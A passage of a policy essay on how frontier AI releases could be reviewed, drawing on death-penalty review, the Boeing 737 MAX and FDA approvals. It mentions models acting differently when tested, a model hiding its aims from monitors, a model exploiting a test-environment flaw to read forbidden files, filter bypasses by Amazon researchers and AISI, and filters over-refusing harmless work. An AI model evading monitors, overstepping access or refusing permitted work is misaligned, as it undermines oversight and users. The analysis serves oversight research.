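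OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, since nobody is forcing OpenAI to host reviewers. But for the same reason, OpenAI could end the arrangement if the findings became too inconvenient.

### How much access is enough

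Developers resist giving auditors deep access to their models partly because it exposes trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured how much an auditor gains from deep access, compared with more data or computing power. They simulated three audits and varied how far inside a model the auditor could look, how many queries it could make, and how large a neural network it could train to analyse the results.

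One audit estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had a fairly large network, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment depends entirely on the model's outputs.

In another audit, the auditor had to catch a developer who reported the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on how well it separated honest from dishonest responses, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to everything inside the model raised the average to roughly 0.69. Seeing the layer closest to the input helped even when the auditor had already seen the later layers, probably because that layer retained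 information about the real input.

The remaining audit tested for lies by four large language models. Most of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 example conversations but no view inside the model scored 0.90. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 using 100 conversations and 0.98 using all 3,000.

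These results suggest a possible compromise, in which a developer lets a reviewer see selected layers and make many queries without handing over all the weights. But the right layer depends on the question, and if the developer chose it, they could pick one that reveals little, deliberately or not. The first two audits also used small, simple models. In all three, the auditor could learn from examples with known answers, which a reviewer of a new model may not have. The lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, even with full access and the most data.

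### Enough people to do the work

If the Supreme People's Court received 3,000 death sentences a year, its 300 or so specialised staff would have about ten cases each. Its judges can demand more evidence, whereas Transluce can only ask for it.

A comparable staff for AI would not need to be very large. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of at least three areas: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. If each area at each developer needs a team of six, the size of Apollo's, reviewing five leading developers would take 90 people. At $500,000 per person a year, they would cost $45 million annually, three times CAISI's reported budget. That is $9 million per developer, a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions on a single model.

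Finding qualified reviewers is the harder problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many of these evaluators know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways, so even honest reviewers may share a developer's blind spots and make the same mistakes. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-release testing to work inside companies.

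Using AI for some of the work helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI's investigators had so much material that they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

One could require reviewers to wait before joining a developer. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for AI would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also discourage some experts from becoming reviewers. Banning developers' former employees from becoming reviewers would be a mistake, because they often know where to look for problems. It makes more sense to keep them off reviews of their old company for a year or two and pay them well enough to stay in the job.

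### The Boeing 737 MAX

If a regulator lacks experts, it can let the company do some of the checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed Boeing employees to certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf, and it did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

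In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that these arrangements had created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

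The FAA would still have been vulnerable if it had done every check itself. Its own staff decided what training pilots needed, but they relied on Boeing for information. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived those staff about MCAS. An AI regulator could likewise make every decision itself and still approve a dangerous model because the developer had left out a test result.

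Some delegation has a good case. A developer's engineers know their systems best and can run a test the same day, while a government office may need weeks to arrange access. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. It favours private auditors under public supervision, partly because this avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. An international panel of aviation authorities that examined the 737 MAX concluded in 2019 that the extent of delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. It also found that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

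Congress responded in 2020 by restricting delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, letting developers run routine tests while it checks their main assumptions and repeats some of the tests. Suppose a developer reports the results of 200 tests and falsifies ten of them. If each test has a 10% chance of being repeated by the regulator, there is about a 65% chance that it repeats at least one of the falsified ones. But if the developer falsifies only the result of the most important test, the chance that the regulator repeats that test is 10%, so the regulator should always run the most important tests itself.

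## How reliable tests before release are

The Supreme People's Court decides what a defendant did and whether Chinese law allows his execution for it, but a reviewer of a new AI model has to forecast what will happen when a very large number of people use it. That depends on who they are, what tools they connect to the model and what else is available by then. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities vary so much with how people use them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems.

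It is also harder to show that a forecast was wrong than that a conviction was. Teng Xingshan's conviction became untenable once the woman he had supposedly murdered was known to be alive. But if a reviewer puts the risk of a release at 1% and nothing happens, the true risk could still have been 20%. If a catastrophe does happen, the reviewer may have been wrong or just unlucky.

Part of the reviewer's job is closer to the court's. Whether a model can already explain a dangerous procedure is a fact about the present, and anyone with enough access can test it. Most of the uncertainty arises when the reviewer uses that fact to judge harm.

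### Tests of what a model can do

Biology is a good example because Anthropic publishes a lot about how it tests for biological risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it finds this difficult to say with full confidence. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

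Some of the evidence comes from automated tests. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Another test measures whether a model can get a dangerous design past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Although this test is narrow and gives a numerical score, Anthropic admits that the automatic grading may fail designs that would work and pass designs that would not. It plans to drop the test.

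For CB-2, Anthropic relies more heavily on human experts, who try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate its usefulness from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With only three raters and such different ratings, replacing one rater could change the overall impression. The gap may also reflect how well each chemist used the model as much as the model's knowledge.

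In a separate exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. These results are somewhat at odds with the conclusion that the model cannot replace scarce experts. Anthropic responds that the model has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. That is plausible, but a test of five teams on one problem is too small to settle the question.

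Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good results less reassuring.

### What happened when beginners tried it

A model's high score on virology questions does not show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

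Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through most of the individual steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A reviewer who looked only at test scores would probably have overestimated how much these models helped beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests use questions written by experts, who know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, and that beginners often can't do either.

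The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, though. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have hindered the participants slightly or helped them a lot. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and more practised users might have got more help from the AI.

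These models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A reviewer deciding on a new model will therefore usually have a trial of an older one, and will have to guess how much has changed since. The trial is probably most useful for calibrating test scores. If later trials keep showing that the scores overstate the help a beginner gets, reviewers can discount them by roughly the right amount.

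### Tests of safeguards

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can still release the model if it can stop people using that ability. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Testing a filter means counting the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks.

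Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with deliberately strict filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but expected the filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used genomics program called salmon, describes one such case in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026). When he asked Fable to help him rewrite salmon in another programming language, the filter immediately flagged the request and offered him an older model.

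*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Unless the company knowingly gave up some protection, most of the original blocks were mistakes by its later standard.

False alarms are hard to avoid when what you are looking for is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of dangerous sessions and wrongly stops 4% of harmless ones. It will stop about 400 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. A reviewer of whole models has the same problem if dangerous releases are rare, but each false alarm affects everyone who would have used the model.

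The failure in the other direction was much worse, and was unrelated to the filter's accuracy. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's 14 August disclosure that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the biological weapons filters on platforms where paid outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with basic skills.

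Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. The remaining 62 are few compared with 133 million exchanges, but this is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 rarely misses a dangerous conversation.

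A reviewer could have tested the filter thoroughly, found it excellent and still approved a model that thousands of people were using without it. The remedy takes fairly little work. The reviewer would send a forbidden request through every route people can use to reach the model, and confirm each time that the filter blocks and records it.

### Safety cases

No single test is enough to decide whether to release a model, so developers increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one about misalignment, meaning models with aims their makers did not intend. One of its eight claims is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Another is that if it had, its precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

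Numbered claims help critics pinpoint where an argument fails, but they can also make two barriers look more independent than they are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has unnoticed dangerous aims and a 40% chance that the precautions would fail. Multiplying the two makes the risk appear to be 2%. But a model that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. The precautions might then fail almost every time, which would bring the risk close to 5%. The errors of the two tests would be correlated, as the errors of two judges can be. One limitation Anthropic lists is that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

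Outside reviewers have found serious weaknesses in such arguments. METR criticised the rigour of the overall argument in Anthropic's February case about automated research, as well as the company's interpretation of its results. The conclusion may still have been correct, but a court should not approve a death sentence on an argument that a competent second reader found inadequate.

The ratings at the end of these arguments are also rather coarse. In February Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from misalignment very low. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected its summary for Mythos 5, which had mistakenly given the risk as "low" instead of the full analysis's "very low". Seven weeks later the company raised its rating to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So the company changed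 its mind mainly because of accidents, not planned assessments. It deserves credit for raising the rating publicly, but the change suggests that the earlier ratings expressed more confidence than the evidence justified.

### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of the main exercise, which gave teams 16 hours with the model to work on one of two problems. The graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. On one problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and on the other, 14 of 16 did. But no team had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very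 good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at telling which ideas were new or which details mattered.

The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but feasibility stayed low. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed its decision. This criticism seems fair, since a court has its standard before a case arrives, even if it may apply that standard badly.

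He worries more about sudden jumps. Each new model does a little better than the last, so each decision looks easy. He expects that at some point a model will improve sharply, or somebody will find a way around the weaknesses that now hold these models back. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Any one small improvement is unlikely to cross the threshold, which supports Anthropic's method, and Mowshowitz accepts this point for Mythos 5.2. But the risk adds up over many releases. If each new model has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed, the chance that at least one of the next 12 does so is about 11%. And if a jump in capability comes from a trick that users discover later, tests before release could not have found it unless the testers thought of the trick first. This is a reason to demand a much wider safety margin before approving open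 weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

Mowshowitz disagrees outright with another decision, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. In September, Anthropic justified the same decision about Mythos 5.1 partly by saying it had seen no sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI. Days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. Because the estimate is so uncertain and so close to the threshold, whether a model is judged to have crossed it depends largely on who does the measuring.

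### What reviewers have caught and missed

Testing before release has found at least one very serious danger. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking. That decision looks right. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. He can think of only one earlier model that its developer initially withheld entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2. It turned out to be harmless, so withholding it was a false refusal, though he considers the caution reasonable given what people knew then.

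A model's hacking ability is probably easier to test than most dangerous abilities. If a model claims to have found a way into a program, a tester can run the attack on an isolated copy and see within minutes whether it works. A plan for a biological attack may look equally convincing, but nobody can responsibly carry it out to check. Reviewers should therefore expect their error rates to differ a lot between fields, and a good record in cybersecurity is weak evidence that they judge biological risks accurately.

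Second reviewers have caught smaller problems. While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's outside partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated this as low severity. The company also found mistakes in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think they created significant risks at that model's level of ability, but conceded that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

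The missing contractor filters were discovered only after nearly a year, and the break-ins during cybersecurity tests after days or months. Some misuse can appear only after release, because it depends on who the users are. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. A reviewer can predict that some people will try this, but cannot identify them before release.

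These cases shouldn't be used to calculate an error rate. Developers chose which ones to publish, just as the Supreme People's Court chooses which decisions to post, and neither set includes problems that nobody has found yet.

### What fifty releases without a catastrophe would prove

Suppose that developers have released 50 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. Statisticians often treat a value of p as implausible if it makes the observed record less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves

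(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 5.8%. There is a convenient shortcut called the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Here 3/50 is 6%. A 6% risk of catastrophe per release would be appalling, and the record of 50 releases cannot rule it out.

To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, which would take 60 years at 50 releases a year. The calculation also holds only if the risk stays the same from one release to the next. Each new model can do things the previous ones could not, so a safe record with weak models is not much evidence that strong ones are safe.

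The record is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer performs. It limits only the share of all proposed releases that are dangerous and get past the review. That share could be 6% because 6% of proposals are dangerous and the reviewer misses them all, or because 60% are dangerous and the reviewer catches nine in ten. Counting catastrophes cannot distinguish these two cases.

Courts are much better placed because they handle thousands of broadly similar cases. They still don't know their own error rate, so Gross and colleagues could only estimate how many people on American death rows were innocent. China's review has the same problem. Suppose that only one in 20 wrongful executions is ever discovered. A court that knew of no mistakes might still have executed up to about 60 innocent people, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three discoverable cases, each representing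 20 wrongful executions. A catastrophe is less likely than a wrongful conviction to go undetected, but people could easily miss a particular model's contribution to it.

### How to measure a reviewer

Planting faults in models and counting how many a reviewer catches would measure its accuracy without waiting for disasters. The faults could include disabled safeguards and hidden dangerous abilities. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted faults, its true detection rate for such faults is probably between about 61% and 79%. If it catches 14 of 20, the range is roughly 50% to 90%, so a few trials would not be enough. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the test would overstate the reviewer's accuracy. Even so, a reviewer that often misses planted faults should not approve open-weight releases.

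Blind double reviews, in which two teams examine the same model without seeing each other's findings, can help estimate how many real faults remain. If one team finds 12 serious problems and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the second team found half of the first team's problems. It presumably found about half of all the problems too, which implies a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. If the teams share blind spots, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low, but it still gives a minimum, which nobody has now.

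Anthropic tried something related when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice report on misalignment risk with two reviews of it, one by others at Anthropic and one by METR. This was a good way to expose weak arguments. But both reviews started from Anthropic's own account, so the overlap between their findings could not be used to estimate how many problems everyone had missed.

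Reviewers could also publish forecasts. Hong and colleagues collected predictions before their results were known, and comparing the two showed that the forecasters had guessed far too high. A reviewer who approves a model could give probabilities for lesser events over the following six months, such as someone defeating the filters or the developer having to restrict access. If a reviewer gives 40 such events a 10% chance each and 12 happen instead of about four, the reviewer is too optimistic, and regulators would learn this within months.

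Scoring those forecasts requires good incident records, which hardly exist. The OECD's incident monitor is a start, but it mixes accidents with other news. For example, its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) covers the publication of a risk report. OpenAI's list of 19 cases is more informative, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times the agents ran without trouble. A law could require developers to report both numbers, along with near misses. Reviewers would have to check that the underlying logs exist, because the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters had also switched off the logging.

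## What a refusal or a delay would do

During a review, a condemned prisoner stays in custody and the delay doesn't weaken the sentence, but an AI model goes out of date while it waits. A reviewer of AI models therefore has less time than the Supreme Court's judges, and more need for decisions between approval and refusal.

### The cost of waiting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 84 and 69 days, an average of about 77. At that pace, Anthropic would release five more models during a 390-day review, the median length in Dui Hua's latest batch of Chinese cases. Even the shortest review in that batch took 93 days, longer than either gap.

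The American government has much shorter reviews in mind. The June order provides for up to 30 days of early access, and Tom's Hardware reports that a draft provided for 90. If reviews had taken 90 days, each Fable model would still have been under review when its successor was ready. A 30-day review would take up about two-fifths of the average gap between models.

A 30-day delay would hurt a developer more if its rivals didn't have to wait, because it would lose 30 days of its lead. Those are probably the most valuable days, since Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026) puts most of a frontier model's commercial return in the period just after release. If all developers wait equally long, none falls behind, and progress need not slow much, because a developer can train its next model while the reviewer examines the current one. Customers would get each model a month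 late, but new models would arrive as often as before.

During a month's delay, the public loses whatever good the model would have done. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners in June, the company objected that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The objection is fair, but even a large loss can be worth accepting. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year, so that about 82 people would die because of a 30-day delay. The delay is still worth it if the review lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people by more than about 1 in 1,200. An open-weight release of a model with serious biological abilities might well meet that condition, while a minor update to a hosted model probably would not.

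Unless the review also covers internal use, the developer's staff can keep using the model while everyone else waits. A long review would then widen the gap between the company and the outside world, including the people trying to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. Holding back only the step that nobody can undo would be better. A developer that has applied to publish its weights could meanwhile offer the model as a hosted service, if a quicker check found that acceptable.

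### The 18-day block

The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June show how much disruption a blunt refusal can cause. They barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested on the same task could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

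If those tests are right, the block prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used another model. In that case, it was a false refusal that affected a very large number of people. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only the technique in the report. Officials who had just learned of one way around the safeguards had some reason to wonder whether there were others.

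Comparing a model with what is already available is a sensible way to estimate the harm it adds. As a legal standard, though, this comparison would let every developer match the riskiest model on the market, so one careless open-weight release would permanently lower the standard for all of them.

Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained Fable now refused basic biology questions too. These false refusals still do much less harm than losing the whole model, since a programmer whose request triggers the filter gets an answer from an older model.

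### Decisions between approval and refusal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "release gate" where regulators could approve a model, refuse it, or ask the developer for further tests, stronger safeguards or more training on different data if the tests did not show that it was acceptably safe. A request for more tests is useful only if the regulator says what is missing and what result would be good enough, because otherwise it amounts to a refusal that the regulator does not have to justify.

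Limited access is already common. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, then released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later. Organisations with a good reason to need answers that Fable's filters block can apply for Mythos through the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These programmes make strict filters easier to defend, provided the vetting is quick and small laboratories can pass it.

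A staged release adds users gradually. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with selected partners for 13 days while the government ran more tests, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. That may have been long enough to find accidents and technical faults, but it could reveal little about deliberate misuse, because vetted partners are the users least likely to attempt it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a model. A preview for 1,000 ordinary users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a preview for 1,000 vetted users would have a smaller chance. A million ordinary users would include about ten. So a staged release needs a stage with ordinary users, under strong filters and close monitoring, before the developer relaxes those safeguards.

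Limited access resembles a suspended death sentence because both postpone an irreversible step to see what happens first. A prisoner who commits no intentional crime during the reprieve is no longer in danger of execution. But when a restricted model causes no trouble for two months, its developer normally takes this as a reason to release it more widely, which brings the irreversible step closer. An AI reviewer should therefore ask for positive evidence at each stage rather than let access widen automatically when a waiting period ends.

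The restriction is also less secure than a prison. Fable contains everything that Mythos does, and mainly the filters keep the dangerous parts from the public. Anthropic disclosed that before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief test, towards a technique that would bypass the filters for a whole range of harmful requests. An open-weight equivalent of Fable isn't possible because users could remove the filters, so a developer that wants to publish a model's weights would have to choose a weaker model rather than release a strong one on probation.

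### What happened with drugs

For decades, drug regulators have had to weigh the risk of approving a bad drug against the risk of delaying a good one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally wants at least two good trials before a company may sell a new drug. Economists such as Sam Peltzman have argued since the 1970s that this caution does more harm than good, because patients go without useful drugs during the trials and the review. Officials who want to avoid blame will tend to be too slow, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a good one. Officials reviewing AI deployments would face the same temptation, though rich developers are better than patients at making officials notice a delay.

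Many drugs turn out to have safety problems even after a slow review. The systematic review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. The figure matches a count by Downing and colleagues, who found later safety events for 71 of 222 drugs. Most often the FDA added a boxed warning, its most serious kind, and the drug stayed on sale.

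Not all of these are false approvals. Once doctors know about a rare side effect, they can avoid giving the drug to patients at risk, and the drug may still do far more good than harm. Withdrawals are a better measure of outright mistakes, and they are much rarer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route from 2011 to 2020. Thirty-six later had some safety action, but companies withdrew only two for safety reasons. Withdrawals also miss some mistakes, because somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with the drug.

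Faster approval seems to be associated with more safety problems later. According to the same systematic review, drugs approved through an accelerated route were 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning after approval. This may be partly because these drugs treat serious diseases, for which doctors and patients accept stronger drugs and less evidence. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how the FDA has responded by studying drugs throughout their use, with more of the evidence coming after approval.

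The most useful lesson for AI is that a review before release needs monitoring and recall after it. Drug trials miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear, and tests of a model similarly miss uses nobody has thought of. A law could make approval of a hosted model conditional on logging misuse, reporting incidents and passing another review after, say, three months. If the developer failed to report, the approval would lapse. Some of this monitoring already exists, since Anthropic keeps data from its strongest models for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

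Monitoring would have to work much faster than it does for drugs. The median time from approval to the first safety action for those cancer drugs was 2.2 years. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about ten more models in that time. Drugs also harm mainly the people who take them, who have a reason to tell a doctor, whereas someone who uses a model to break into a bank will not report the harm.

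None of this helps after an open-weight release, so the review before one deserves more time than the review of a hosted model.

### Several developers

When the Supreme People's Court refuses to approve an execution, no other court can go ahead with it. A reviewer of AI deployments that refuses a model can't be sure of the same result, because another developer may release a similar one.

Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of making a catastrophic release in some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

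1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A review that stops 80% of dangerous releases lowers each developer's chance of making one from 5% to 1%, but only if the developer has to submit to it.

| Who must submit to review | Dangerous releases the review stops | Chance of at least one catastrophic release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 23% |
| Three of the five | 80% | 12% |
| Three of the five | All | 10% |
| Four of the five | 80% | 9% |
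| All five | 80% | 5% |

A perfect review that binds only three of the five developers leaves about twice as much risk as a mediocre one that binds all five. So once a review works moderately well, its supporters may reduce risk more by extending it to more developers than by improving its tests. If the developers tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than 23%, but several could happen at once.

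The table also leaves out how unreviewed developers might respond. If a strict review drove customers or researchers to them, their releases could become riskier than before. But these developers might also copy the safeguards that reviewers had made their competitors invent.

### Developers in other countries

A national review cannot stop people from downloading weights published abroad, so protection against dangerous open weights depends on the most lenient country with a capable developer. Suppose five countries each run a review that wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models, and a developer can publish its weights from any of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one country approves a given dangerous model, compared with 20% under a single review.

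A refusal in one country can still give software companies time to prepare. Huxiu expects a leading model's abilities to reach smaller and cheaper open models within months, and companies could use those months to fix vulnerabilities if they had access to the stronger model. But strict national controls may speed up competition. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that when Washington restricts access to the best models, other countries have a strong incentive to build their own. A country that did so might feel little obligation to follow American safety rules.

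*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to harmonise national rules and check that countries enforce them. Under a separate agreement on chips, countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced ones. According to the paper, chip controls have an advantage over nuclear controls because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods it considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors would start with a register of chips and random audits, and later add controls built into the chips.

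This gives countries a real reason to join, which most proposals for cooperation lack. But it is slow, since the nuclear system took decades to build, and its leverage would shrink as excluded countries learned to make their own chips. If those countries decided early that the agreement was meant to hold them back, the agreement could make cooperation on safety harder.

A smaller first step would be to share refusals. When one country's reviewer found a serious danger, the others would pause any similar release until they had seen the evidence. They would not have to agree on a common standard, and a developer could no longer take a refused model to the next country unnoticed. Even this may conflict with current American practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the White House framework prevents developers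 from sharing models with other governments.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics worry that a review would protect the largest companies from competition. Paperwork and testing cost a small developer about as much as a large one. A $10 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one. Open-weight developers have the added problem that they cannot offer filters or gradual access as a compromise.

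Secrecy has made this worse in the American framework. The White House previewed it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that knows the tests can prepare for them while its rivals guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It could also favour some customers, because officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get a new model first, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. A bank on the list could fix its software weeks before a competitor that wasn't on it.

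A law could avoid most of this by exempting models well below the frontier, publishing the rules and paying for the tests from a fund to which large developers contribute most. A small company that trains a model as dangerous as the leading companies' models should still face the same test, because the company's size would make no difference to the victims. The burden on open-weight developers would remain, and it is partly justified because nobody can correct their mistakes.

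Competitors could help a reviewer, since an AI review has no defendant with a motive to look for flaws. Amazon, which develops its own models, found the weakness that led to the June block. A reviewer could invite such reports, as long as it repeated the test, compared the result with other models' results and gave the developer a chance to respond before it acted. Otherwise companies could easily halt each other's products.

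### Political misuse

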